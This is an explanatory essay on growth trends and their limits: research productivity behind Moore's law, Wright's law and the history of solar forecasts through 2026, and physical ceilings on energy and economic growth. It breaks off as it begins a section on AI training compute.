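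With L fixed, δL^a is a constant, which we can call k, and the equation becomes dA/dt = kA^(1−b). Multiplying both sides by bA^(b−1) gives

d(A^b)/dt = bk

so A^b grows by the same amount every year. Starting from A₀, the technology at time t is

A(t) = (A₀^b + bkt)^(1/b)

This is a power of time. If b is ½, for example, technology eventually grows as the square of time.

For exponential growth, the proportional growth rate δL^a/A^b has to stay constant. L^a must therefore grow as fast as A^b. If technology grows at the rate g and the number of researchers at the rate n, this means that

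g = an/b

With a constant number of researchers, n is zero, and so is the long-run rate of exponential growth.

In the chip data, the number of researchers grew by about 6.7% a year and the number of transistors by 35%, which gives a rough value for b of 0.19 if a is 1. The following table uses this value to estimate what would have happened if the industry had kept its research effort at the 1971 level.

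| Years after 1971 | Growth in transistors per chip, doubling every two years | Growth with the 1971 research effort | Doubling time with the 1971 effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32-fold | 14-fold | 3.3 years |
| 20 | 1,000-fold | 80-fold | 4.7 years |
| 30 | 33,000-fold | 300-fold | 6.0 years |
| 43 | 3 million-fold | 1,100-fold | 7.8 years |

After 43 years, the smaller industry would have reached the level the real one reached in about 1991. This is only an illustration, since it assumes that b stayed constant and that the economists measured the effort correctly. If researchers often duplicate one another's work, a is below 1 and the 1971 team would have done somewhat better.

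Chips also had an unusually low b. At 0.19, each doubling needed only about 14% more researchers than the last. By comparison, an economy whose technology grows by 2% a year while its research effort grows by 4.3%, the average American rate since the 1930s, has a b of about 2.2 on the same assumptions. Each doubling then needs more than four times as many researchers as the last. Research productivity in chips fell quickly mainly because the industry went through so many doublings. Each one required a comparatively small increase in researchers, which helps to explain why the growth lasted so long.

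### When scientists outnumber people

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price estimated that the number of scientists had doubled about every 15 years for some three centuries. This growth explains why most of the scientists who have ever lived are still alive, which people often take as a sign that their own time is special. If scientists live for 45 years after starting their careers, or three doubling times, about seven in eight of all scientists up to that point will be alive at any moment, and this was as true in 1700 as in 1960.

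The population grew much more slowly than science. Price calculated that if science grew by another factor of a hundred, there would be two scientists for every man, woman, child and dog. At one doubling every 15 years, this would take only a century. The growth of science therefore had to level off in an S-curve, and he suspected that it had already begun to slow.

Price was certainly right that the size of the population sets a firm limit on the number of researchers, but he had no good way to tell when growth would begin to slow. The slowdown took longer than he suspected, at least in the United States, where Bloom and colleagues measured growth of 4.3% a year from the 1930s to the 2000s. That corresponds to a doubling every 16 years, almost the same as Price's historical rate.

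A technology depends on researchers roughly as bacteria depend on food. While the number of researchers grows, the technology can keep improving at the same percentage rate, and its growth curve shows no sign of a limit. However, discoveries do not use up researchers as cells use up glucose. If the number of researchers stops growing, the technology keeps improving more slowly, whereas bacteria with a fixed supply of food stop growing completely once they have eaten it.

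A field can also grow faster than the total supply of researchers by attracting them from other fields. Between 1971 and 2014, research on chips grew about 18-fold, while American research as a whole grew about sixfold, based on its average growth rate. Chip research seems to have roughly tripled its share, although the comparison is loose because the chip companies were spread around the world. A field's share can keep growing for some time, but it cannot exceed 100%. When someone asked Alexander what would happen when the world ran out of people to turn into researchers, he replied that AI systems might be doing research by then.

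### Will there always be another technology?

Even if chips reach their limit, computing may continue to improve by other means. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that computing normally advances this way. In his account, it moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Each technology followed an S-curve, and whenever one approached its limit, pressure grew to develop the next. Kurzweil expected integrated circuits to reach their limit by 2020 and three-dimensional molecular computing to replace them.

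Long-run data support part of Kurzweil's account. Nagy and colleagues studied six measures of information technology: storage, data transmission and calculation speed, and the cost of each. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century, so they span several of the changes of technology Kurzweil describes. The researchers could reject a simple exponential in all six and found that progress had been super-exponential, with doubling times that became shorter.

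They could not tell which super-exponential curve was right. A hyperbola fitted the data well, and so did two exponentials with different growth rates joined end to end. Kurzweil's own proposal, in which the growth rate grows exponentially, fitted almost as well. The curves lie close together over the period of the data and diverge widely after it. The dates at which the hyperbolas would reach infinity were too uncertain to be useful.

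Jones's equation, g = an/b, provides a less mysterious explanation for the acceleration. It implies that technology speeds up if research effort grows at a rising rate, as it presumably did when computing grew from a few inventors into a major industry. If so, the acceleration could last only as long as the accelerating recruitment that caused it. The data also came from a 2006 compilation, which was too early to show what happened after Dennard scaling failed.

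A successor may also fail to arrive on time. In 2003 Moore pointed out that well over $100 billion of research had gone into semiconductors, and that a competing technology would have to match all of it more or less in one step. He remembered how difficult it had been for chips to replace magnetic memory, which had much less investment behind it. The longer a technology improves, the harder it becomes to replace. More than twenty years later, nearly all computing still runs on silicon transistors. Manufacturers now stack chips in layers, which adds the third dimension Kurzweil described, but no molecular computer competes with these chips.

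In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, the physicist Theodore Modis (2012) argued against an endless series of S-curves, saying that small curves fit together into a larger one, which levels off in turn. The discovery of the stable chemical elements, for example, came in four waves over three centuries and ended because there were no more to find. For chips, he expected at most three more doublings, with a ceiling by the late 2020s.

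Growth in transistor counts did slow, but they passed the ceiling Modis had predicted. Nvidia's largest chip of 2012 had 7.1 billion transistors, and each of the two pieces of silicon in its 2024 chip has 104 billion, almost 15 times as many. The count doubled about every three years instead of every two. Modis also thought that internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72% of the population, but it is now above 90%. He repeated Pearl and Reed's mistake of fitting a logistic curve to find a ceiling without knowing what would limit growth. Culpepper (2015) similarly objected, in *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, that Modis had not explained what sets K, the ceiling in his equation.

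Modis also applied his method to history as a whole. He collected lists of major turning points, from the Big Bang to the internet, and found that they came closer together over time. If this trend were exponential, five more should have arrived between 2009 and 2021, while his logistic curve put the next one in 2033. Modis (2024) reported in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* that none of the five had appeared, which counts against the exponential.

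Turning points are much harder to count than transistors. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) added the emergence of AI as a turning point and dated it to 2023, ten years before his logistic curve had predicted one. He fitted a new curve that included it and now expects the next turning point in about 2050.

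## Solar panels and the forecasts that expected growth to stop too soon

Wright's law relates progress to how much manufacturers have made so far, rather than to time as Moore's law does. In 1936 the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright observed that the cost of an aeroplane fell by about the same percentage each time the total number built doubled. Researchers have since found this pattern in many other products.

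Solar panels have followed it for decades. Forecasters famously expected their growth to level off sooner than it did, although in 2026 the number of panels installed each year has stopped growing.

### Cheaper with each doubling of production

Let X be cumulative production, meaning all the units anyone has ever made, and let c be the cost of one unit. Wright's law is

c = c₀(X/X₀)^(−w)

Each doubling of X multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). Solar panels have become roughly 20% cheaper with each doubling, which makes w about 0.32.

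If cumulative production grows exponentially at the rate g, then X = X₀e^(gt) and the cost is c₀e^(−wgt). Cost then falls exponentially over time as well, at the rate wg. With a doubling every two years, for example, solar panels would get 10.6% cheaper each year. This is close to the actual average since 1980 of about 10% a year, according to Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*

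The cost of solar panels falls more slowly if sales stop growing. The world has installed about 3,000 gigawatts (GW) of panels, measured by the power they produce in full sunlight. A gigawatt is a billion watts. The table shows what Wright's law implies if manufacturers sell 600 GW every year from now on.

| Cumulative production (GW) | Years needed | Total fall in cost | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
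| 3,000 to 6,000 | 5 | 20% | 4.4% |
| 6,000 to 12,000 | 10 | 20% | 2.2% |
| 12,000 to 24,000 | 20 | 20% | 1.1% |

Wright's law holds in every row, but the price has stopped falling exponentially over time because the market has filled up. Someone who looked only at yearly prices might wrongly conclude that engineers were running out of improvements.

Production grew exponentially for so long partly because cheaper panels sell better. Suppose yearly sales rise by ε% for each 1% fall in price. Sales are then proportional to c^(−ε), and Wright's law gives

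dX/dt = kX^(wε)

where k is a constant. This has the same form as Jones's equation for ideas, with wε in place of φ. Growth is exponential only if wε is exactly 1, so each 1% price cut would have to raise yearly sales by about 3.1%. Nothing keeps ε at that value, and it probably falls once the most eager buyers have their panels. In practice, government subsidies also paid for much of the growth, especially while panels were expensive.

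It also isn't certain that production causes the savings. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) mentions that companies may invest in research because they expect to sell more. It also cites fields where costs fell exponentially although experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially. If much of solar's progress came from research that would have happened anyway, flat sales will slow it less than the table implies.

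### Forecasting costs for dozens of technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six such formulas on the costs of 62 technologies. They gave each formula only the data up to some past year and compared its predictions with what happened next, a method called hindcasting. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, closely followed by a general version of Moore's law in which costs fall by a constant percentage each year.

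Wright's law ties costs to cumulative production, while Moore's law has them fall at a steady rate each year. Lafond and colleagues explain that the two were hard to tell apart because production of most technologies in such data grew quite smoothly and exponentially, and in that case both laws predict nearly the same costs. Researchers need technologies whose production speeds up or slows down a lot, and solar may now provide a good test. If sales stay at 600 GW a year for 15 years, Wright's law implies that panels will cost 64% of today's price, while a steady fall of 10% a year would bring them down to 21%.

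Farmer and Lafond studied how wrong such forecasts are likely to be. A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956 and 82 cents in 2013, a fall by a factor of about 2,330 after adjusting for inflation. Not every technology gets cheaper. Coal costs about the same as it did in 1890, after inflation, and nuclear power has become two or three times as expensive since the first commercial plants.

They modelled the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a constant average amount plus a random one, and the next year starts from wherever it has ended up, so past surprises never wear off. Let σ be the typical size of the random change. If a forecaster estimates the trend from m yearly changes and looks h years ahead, the variance of the error is

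σ²(h + h²/m)

The first term comes from future random changes, and the second from misjudging the trend, which matters more in longer forecasts. The next table gives the typical error, as a factor, when σ is 0.10, or about 10% a year.

| Years ahead | Error with 5 years of data | Error with 30 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.37 | 1.27 |
| 10 | 1.73 | 1.44 |
| 20 | 2.72 | 1.78 |

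In the data for 53 technologies, years of unusually fast progress also tended to follow one another, which makes forecast errors somewhat larger. Farmer and Lafond extended the model to allow for this, and the extended model predicted the size of the errors well. The test includes technologies whose trends broke, but such breaks don't happen often enough to make the method useless.

One forecast gave a probability of about 5% that solar panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. If prices had followed the trend and fallen 10% a year from 2013, they would have reached 21 cents per watt by 2026, in 2013 dollars. Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) gives an average of 11.4 euro cents in Europe, well below the trend. American buyers paid a median of 38.5 cents in October, shortly before new import restrictions took effect. Prices fell in both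 places, as the trend predicted, but trade policy has made panels about three times as expensive in America as in Europe, a difference that a cost curve could not have shown.

### Two decades of flat forecasts

Forecasts of how many solar panels people would install have been much less accurate than forecasts of their cost. The best-known come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments and publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. According to Unearthed's *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), published by the campaign group Greenpeace, the outlooks from 2002 to 2010 projected that the world would add between 1 and 5 GW of solar capacity in 2015, but it added about 50 GW.

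The IEA's 2018 outlook started from a much higher level but repeated the pattern. In its main scenario, annual additions declined steadily to 90 GW by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) reports that additions instead passed 600 GW in 2025.

| IEA publication | Annual additions it showed | Actual additions |
|---|---|---|
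| Outlooks of 2002–2010 | 1–5 GW in 2015 | About 50 GW in 2015 |
| Outlook of 2018, main scenario | Steady decline to 90 GW in 2035 | Over 600 GW in 2025 |

The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra drew a chart of these projections and updated it each year. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* shows that the agency kept raising its starting point to match the latest data, but each new projection then held additions roughly flat. When additions are constant, total capacity stops accelerating and grows in a straight line, so the agency was in effect placing the inflection point in the present. Sandberg and colleagues found this error common among people who fit S-curves.

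The IEA replies that its scenarios are not predictions. Its main scenario projected what would happen under policies that governments had adopted or announced, and others assume that governments meet their pledges or cut emissions to net zero. If a scenario assumes no new subsidies and governments then introduce some, faster growth doesn't prove the scenario wrong.

But the defence does not explain most of the forecasting record. If unexpectedly strong policy had been the only problem, the scenarios that assumed strong policy should have come close. A review of the outlooks since 1993, described in pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025), found that even the most progressive scenarios vastly underestimated solar. In 2016 the climate news site Carbon Brief found the same pattern in the agency's five-year market forecasts. Each forecast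 showed renewable growth falling in the first year and then continuing at a steady, lower rate, although actual growth had risen every year for a decade.

The IEA did respond to its errors. In 2020 it expected the Covid-19 pandemic to hold back construction, but the pandemic had little effect. Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* reports that in 2021 the IEA raised its forecast for wind and solar growth by another 25%.

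Astral Codex Ten uses Hoekstra's chart to mock people who predict the end of a trend just because it has lasted a long time. The essay also says that solar deployment grows at the same rate every year, which was a poor description by the time it appeared in 2026. Annual installations grew by 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and only 12% in 2025, according to figures from the trade association SolarPower Europe reported in pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026).

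### Fewer panels in 2026

Annual installations are now falling. The table compares three organisations' figures, in gigawatts. The IEA's figures come from Øvrebø (2026), *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*, those of the research company BloombergNEF come from Joule Post, and those of SolarPower Europe come from GreentechLead's *Global Solar Market Hits Record 664 GW in 2025*.

| Organisation | Installed in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Change |
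|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | 634 | 547 | −14% |
| BloombergNEF | 655 | 556 | −15% |
| SolarPower Europe | 664 | 612 | −8% |

SolarPower Europe made its forecast by June, and the others made theirs in November. The IEA calls the expected fall in solar additions the first in more than a decade, while SolarPower Europe calls it the first in over 20 years. However, the data company GlobalData counts an earlier fall in 2018, according to Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026).

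China accounts for the whole decline. BloombergNEF expects Chinese installations to fall from 383 GW to 243 GW, while its figures for the rest of the world imply an increase from 272 GW to 313 GW, or 15%.

Until 2025, Chinese solar farms sold their electricity at a fixed, guaranteed price. The government then announced that projects finished after May would have to compete for contracts covering only part of the new capacity, and sell the rest of their electricity on the open market. Patel (2026), in *Why China's solar boom is slowing down*, shows that developers rushed to beat the deadline, installing 45 GW in April 2025 and 93 GW in May, then only 14 GW in June. In April 2026 they installed 10 GW. Some of the fall in 2026 therefore occurred because developers had brought projects forward into 2025.

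Analysts disagree about how much of the rest is temporary. David Fishman, of the energy consultancy Lantau Group, wrote in a post quoted by Patel that blaming weak demand was a "major oversimplification", because developers and banks were still learning how to finance projects without guaranteed prices. If he is right, installations should recover as they learn. BloombergNEF sees a more lasting cause, saturation. In the biggest solar markets, solar farms produce so much at midday that prices collapse and grid operators have to switch some of them off (curtailment).

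Fishman's explanation fits the timing better, and growth outside China suggests that the world market is not yet saturated. But low midday prices also made the Chinese reform so damaging, because it removed the guaranteed price that had protected developers from them. Many projects in provinces with a lot of solar no longer reach the 6.5% to 8% return that Chinese developers typically require, so developers postpone them.

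This time the IEA was right. In October 2025 it forecast almost 600 GW of new solar capacity for that year and then a drop to just over 500 GW in 2026, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. Anyone who keeps predicting a slowdown will eventually be right, so the IEA deserves little credit for the number alone, but more for its reasons. It pointed to policy changes in China and the United States, as pv magazine USA's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reported at the time, and the Chinese reform did cause the fall.

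In 2024 the IEA expected the world to add 5,500 GW of renewable capacity by 2030, but a year later it cut this to 4,600 GW, according to RTÉ's *IEA trims renewables outlook*. BloombergNEF forecast 649 GW for 2026 in both December 2025 and August 2026, then lowered this to 584 GW in October and 556 GW in November. Its analysts noted that most of their profession had seriously underestimated solar for nearly two decades, and that the forecasts for 2026 "turn out to have been too optimistic".

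### A ceiling without a date

The ceiling on solar power can be estimated roughly from electricity demand, because people don't build panels to generate electricity that won't be used. Panels generated about 2,800 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours) in 2025, more than 8% of the world's electricity, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). The world total is therefore a little under 35,000 TWh. Solar output had more than doubled since 2022, so the next table assumes a doubling every three years.

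| Ceiling for solar output | Doublings left after 2025 | Year reached |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of present electricity | 1.6 | 2030 |
| Half of present electricity | 2.6 | 2033 |
| All present electricity | 3.6 | 2036 |
| Five times present electricity | 6.0 | 2043 |

The last row allows for electricity replacing other fuels, since electricity supplies only about a fifth of the energy that people and businesses use. Even with this generous ceiling, steady exponential growth would have to end by the early 2040s. Like the limit on births that ruled out von Foerster's formula, this calculation gives the latest date by which such growth must end. Growth in installations ended much earlier, when solar supplied less than a tenth of the world's electricity.

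One limit on solar growth is that panels in a country produce their electricity at about the same time of day. The IEA's figures imply that the average panel generated about 13% of what it would have produced in constant full sunlight. So if a country gets 13% of its yearly electricity from solar, its panels could meet its entire average demand whenever they were all in full sun. Panels never all reach full output together, and people use more electricity by day than by night, so the real threshold is somewhat higher than 13%. Once a country passes it, a new panel mostly adds electricity when there is already too much.

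This limit depends on batteries, which move midday electricity to the evening, and on power lines, which carry it to places where it is still needed. Joule Post reports that American batteries could deliver 55.7 GW in September 2026. To predict when solar growth will slow in a particular country, a forecaster has to predict the price of batteries, how quickly grid companies will get permission for new lines, and whether the government will keep protecting solar farms from low prices. Wright's law helps predict the price of batteries, but a government can decide whether to keep protecting solar farms in a single announcement, as China's did.

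The IEA and BloombergNEF both expect annual solar installations to start growing again in 2027, though more slowly than before. The IEA forecasts 632 GW in 2030 and BloombergNEF forecasts 658 GW, both about the same as in 2025. In a separate IEA scenario that assumes no new policies, installations average 540 GW a year until 2035, mainly because grids have difficulty absorbing more, according to pv magazine.

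Neither path looks like the second half of a logistic curve. If 2025 had been the curve's inflection point, total capacity would level off at 5,600 GW, twice that year's 2,800 GW. On the IEA's forecast, the world will pass that level in about 2030 while still adding more than 600 GW a year. If additions then stayed at 600 GW a year and panels lasted 30 years, capacity would level off only at 18,000 GW, when all new panels would be replacing old ones. At the present output per panel, that capacity would generate about 60% as much electricity as the world uses today.

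## Energy use and economic output over the coming centuries

The limit on solar power rises if people use more electricity. It is harder to judge whether energy use as a whole has a limit, because engineers can replace one energy source with another, much as they replaced propellers with jets. Some physicists and economists have therefore looked for limits that would hold regardless of what anyone invents. They found several, but at ordinary rates of growth the nearest are centuries away.

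### Waste heat

In *Galactic-Scale Energy* (Do the Math, 2011), the physicist Tom Murphy reported that American energy use had grown by about 2.9% a year since 1650. For convenience, he lowered the rate to 2.3% so that energy use would rise tenfold every century. He repeated the exercise in *Limits to economic growth* (2022) with world energy use, which was by then about 18 trillion watts.

Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat. The Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more only if it gets warmer. Its temperature therefore settles at the level where the heat going out equals the heat coming in. Murphy's formula for the surface temperature is

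T = ((S + p) / 4σ)^(1/4) + 33

where T is in degrees above absolute zero and σ is a physical constant. S is the sunlight the Earth absorbs, about 960 watts for each square metre of the disc it presents to the Sun, and p is the waste heat spread over the same area. The 33 degrees are a rough allowance for greenhouse gases. In 2000, p was only about 0.1 watts. The table uses his formula to calculate what happens if it grows tenfold every century.

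| Year | Energy use (TW) | Average surface temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 14 | 15 |
| 2100 | 140 | 15 |
| 2200 | 1,400 | 16 |
| 2300 | 14,000 | 22 |
| 2400 | 140,000 | 69 |
| 2430 | 280,000 | 103 |

Murphy's statement that the surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years is therefore correct. The waste heat causes little warming for two centuries, but it warms the planet by more than 45 degrees between 2300 and 2400. Slower growth would delay boiling, to almost a thousand years from now at 1% a year, but wouldn't prevent it.

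Solar panels add little extra heat to the Earth because they mostly collect sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, but the supply of sunlight is limited. In a 2011 post, Murphy estimated that panels with an efficiency of 20% would produce about 7,000 TW if they covered all the land on Earth. Energy use growing by 2.3% a year from 18 TW would exceed that in about 260 years. Fusion plants, or satellites that beam power to Earth, could supply more energy, but that energy would add to the heat.

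People could also use the energy somewhere other than Earth. Murphy calculated that if their use kept growing, they would need the Sun's entire output after 1,300 years and the output of all 100 billion stars in the galaxy 1,100 years later. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so nobody could collect the energy in time.

Murphy extended past growth far into the future to show that doing so leads to absurd results, not to predict what will happen. He noted that energy use grew mainly because the population grew and people discovered fossil fuels, and that its growth has weakened over the last 50 years. Waste heat is a minor problem today, about a tenth as large as the heat imbalance behind climate change.

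### Growth without more energy

An economy might keep growing after its energy use stops growing, because people also pay for things that need little energy, such as counselling or fine art. Economists call this decoupling, and it has already happened in part. According to Murphy, the world economy has grown by about 3% a year while energy use has grown by 2%, as the energy needed per dollar of output fell by about 1% a year.

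Some of the fall in energy use per unit of economic output came from more efficient machines, but their efficiency has limits. Electric motors already turn 80–90% of their electricity into motion, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum for white light. Some of the fall is also only apparent. A study of Switzerland that Murphy cites found that much of the apparent fall there came from moving industry abroad.

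Murphy then supposed that decoupling could continue anyway. He assumed that physical goods such as food, energy and materials make up half the economy when their supply stops growing, and that the economy as a whole keeps growing tenfold every century. Physical goods would then be 5% of the economy after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. Murphy found it ludicrous that goods nobody can live without would become almost free.

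For the first century or two, this is less absurd than he suggests. If incomes rise tenfold and the share spent on food falls to a tenth of what it was, people still spend the same amount on food. It becomes absurd later, because after about 960 years at constant prices, an average person could buy the world's entire yearly supply of food, energy and materials with one year's income.

Prices would rise long before then, as richer people competed for a fixed supply. Murphy concluded that physical goods would keep some minimum share of the economy and that growth would therefore stop. In his example the minimum is 25%, so the economy can double only once.

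The conclusion does not follow if the share stays up because prices rise. Let s be the share of spending that goes to physical goods, whose supply is constant, and suppose that everything else grows at the rate g. Statisticians remove price changes when they measure output, so real output grows at the rate

(1 − s)g

If s stays at 25%, output keeps growing at three quarters of g. Growth stops only if s approaches 100%, with people giving up almost everything else to pay for food and energy. That could happen if they cannot manage with less food and energy, but Murphy does not show that it would. The dispute often divides natural scientists from economists, and Malani argues in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* that the two sides have lacked a common framework for resolving it.

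His price argument is therefore weaker than his argument about heat. It does not settle whether g can stay above zero forever, that is, whether people can keep getting more and more value from the same energy and matter.

### More economies than atoms

Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, tested this over a longer period in 2021. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, assumed growth of 2% a year, roughly the recent rate in the United States. Output then doubles every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it is

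1.02^8200 ≈ 3 × 10^70

times its present size. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms. Karnofsky reached that figure by taking the highest estimate he found of the galaxy's mass and treating all of it as hydrogen, the lightest atom. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies as large as today's entire world economy.

He based this on an earlier calculation by the economist Robin Hanson. In *Limits To Growth* (Overcoming Bias, 2009), Hanson said the world economy was doubling about every 15 years. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 10^200 in 10,000 years, and each atom in the galaxy would have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's standard of living. Much slower growth could not continue indefinitely either. An economy that doubled only once a century would grow by a factor of 10^3010 in a million years.

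Settling more of space does not help for long. If nothing travels faster than light, then after t years people can have reached at most a sphere with a radius of t light-years, whose volume is proportional to t³. That volume grows at the proportional rate

3/t

If a civilization expanded in every direction at the speed of light, the volume it occupied would be growing by 2% a year after 150 years and by only 0.3% a year after 1,000 years. Between year 1,000 and year 10,000, the volume would grow a thousandfold, while an economy growing by 2% a year would grow by a factor of about 10^77. The supply of matter would grow even more slowly than the volume, because the galaxy is a thin disc and the sphere would soon extend beyond it into nearly empty space.

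Nick Szabo, a computer scientist, accepted this argument but doubted that atoms were the right thing to count. In *Staving Off Cosmic Malthus* (Unenumerated, 2009), he suggested that an advanced civilisation might store information in light instead. He estimated that light made from the Sun's matter could hold 10^97 bits, though converting the matter may be impossible. That is about 10^40 bits for every atom in the solar system. Growth of 2% a year would reach a factor of 10^40 in less than 5,000 years, so even this would only postpone the limit, as Szabo acknowledged.

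### How valuable could an atom become?

The economist Bryan Caplan objected to Hanson on Econlib (2009) that "economics is about value, not matter." He expected working virtual reality within a century and asked why the economy could not then grow forever inside simulations, where everyone could rule a universe.

Hanson replied by working out what such a high standard of living would mean. Suppose people value income by its square root, so that an income four times as high is worth twice as much to them. Someone at subsistence level could either take twenty times that income for certain or roll 69 ten-sided dice and get 10^140 times as much if every die came up 1. The certain income is worth about 4.5 on this scale. The gamble has one chance in 10^69 of a prize worth 10^70, so it is worth 10, and the person should roll the dice. Hanson thought no experience could be good enough for a human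 to accept that bet.

In Econlib's *Robin's Atoms* (2009), Caplan then imagined a universe with one inhabitant and a virtual reality machine in which anything he thinks of happens. He suggested that this person's standard of living might be infinitely higher than ours. Hanson asked whether that person, starting from an ordinary life, would give up half his income for an arbitrarily small chance of using the machine.

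In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky tried to estimate as generously as possible how large the economy could become. The estimate assumes that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world produces in a year, and that for every atom in the galaxy, one person lives a full year of such seconds. An economy growing at 2% a year would reach this value in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky got 9,150 by putting ten times too many seconds in a year, so a tenfold error changes the result very little.) Another 1,200 years of growth would require each of those lives to become 20 billion times better still.

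Neither Hanson nor Karnofsky proved that 2% growth for 10,000 years is impossible. Their argument depends on what humans can value, and Hanson allowed that someone might design creatures that could value an experience more highly than humans can. Karnofsky wrote that his argument "was never meant to be a mathematical proof", but it shows that anyone who expects such growth needs a better reason than a trend a few centuries old. Even *This can go on pt 1*, a reply to Karnofsky, agrees that 2% growth for 8,200 years seems unfeasible.

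### The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972), the most famous study of limits to growth, projected that they would arrive much sooner. It used a computer model called World3 to study how population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources affect one another. The Club of Rome, an international group concerned with the world's long-term problems, commissioned the work.

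In the World3 computer model, population and industrial capital (factories and machines) both grow exponentially until hunger, pollution and resource depletion slow them. These checks often act only after a delay, so a population can grow beyond what its environment can support, as the reindeer on St Matthew Island did.

In the "standard run", which assumes no major change in how people behave, industry uses up the best mines first and then has to spend more and more of its capital extracting what is left. Eventually too little capital remains to replace worn-out factories, and industry collapses. Farming depends on industry for fertiliser and machines, so food runs short and the population falls.

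Meadows and colleagues assumed enough resources to last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. When they doubled that amount, growth in their model lasted only slightly longer before pollution ended it. As with Bartlett's bottles, a larger supply adds little time when use grows exponentially. If use grows by 4% a year, a 250-year supply lasts about 60 years and a 500-year supply about 76.

The model's runs ended in collapse unless both population and industrial capital stopped growing. Even then, resources eventually ran short unless people used them much more sparingly. Meadows and colleagues said their dates were not meaningful and the runs were not exact predictions. But they also wrote that without major change, growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest".

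*Update to Limits to Growth* (Herrington, 2021) compared ten variables with four scenarios from the 2004 version of World3. The last column gives the number of variables that each scenario fit best, including ties.

| Scenario | Assumptions | What ends growth | Best fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Past behaviour continues | Resource shortages, then collapse | 4 |
| Business as usual 2 | Twice the resources | Pollution, then collapse | 6 |
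| Comprehensive technology | Twice the resources and very rapid innovation | Cost of the technology, then a moderate decline | 7 |
| Stabilised world | The same, plus small families and limits on industry | A deliberate choice | 3 |

Most of the data came within 20% of the model's values, which Herrington called a testament to the work behind it. The two best-fitting scenarios both show growth stopping within about a decade of her study. However, the scenarios hardly differ before 2020, just as an exponential and an S-curve hardly differ early on, so earlier data could not show which scenario the world was following. Herrington acknowledged in *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (Club of Rome, 2021) that she could not tell the two best-fitting scenarios apart. The forecast that growth will soon stop therefore depends on the model's assumptions about what happens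 after 2020, which her comparison could not test.

Economists had criticised those assumptions from the start. *Lethal Model 2* (Nordhaus, 1992) described the movement against growth as the latest peak in a cycle of pessimism that began with Malthus. Others, including Carl Kaysen and Robert Solow, objected that World3 gave technology too small a role and had no prices. When a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, which encourages people to use less of it, find more or switch to something else.

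Herrington replied that some scenarios assume very rapid technological progress, 4% a year, and still end in decline. But 4% is not fast for every technology, since solar panels have become cheaper by about 10% a year for decades. Herrington also pointed out that prices cannot correct a problem that nobody pays for, and that governments still subsidise fossil fuels instead of charging for the damage they cause. Her reply is convincing about pollution but less so about minerals, which have market prices. Jørgen Randers, one of the original authors, later admitted that fossil fuels were more plentiful than the standard run assumed. He came to expect that pollution, especially greenhouse gases, would end growth instead.

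### How many doublings are left?

World3 depends on estimates of resources, pollution and human behaviour, any of which could be wrong. Murphy's and Karnofsky's limits are much firmer because they depend mainly on physics, but they are much further away. The table starts from energy use of 18 TW and present economic output. It assumes that energy use grows by 2.3% a year and output by 2%.

| Limit | Doublings left | Years left |
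|---|---|---|
| Solar panels on all land | 9 | 260 |
| Waste heat boils water at the Earth's surface | 14 | 420 |
| Entire output of the Sun | 44 | 1,330 |
| One present world economy per atom in the galaxy | 233 | 8,100 |

These limits mean that growth cannot last forever and that the present is an unusual time. Karnofsky concluded that there can be no more than about 82 centuries in which the economy grows as fast as in this one, unless collapses in between make room for more.

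The limits are almost no help in predicting the next ten years. At 2.3% a year, energy use grows by 26% in a decade, a third of a doubling, and 14 doublings remain before the oceans boil. The limits would also allow energy use to stop growing or to grow twice as fast over that decade. Karnofsky thought economic growth might speed up, for example if AI systems took over research. An economy that doubled every year would reach his limit within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month within about 20.

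## The computing power used to train AI

The computing power used to train the largest AI language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026. At that rate, it doubles every 5.2 months and takes about six years to double 14 times, compared with more than four centuries for energy use that grows by 2.3% a year. Growth this fast may reach a limit many doublings away within a few years.

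Computers train a language model by repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers inside it, called parameters, until it predicts text well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

The compute of one training run is

C = n × s × u × t

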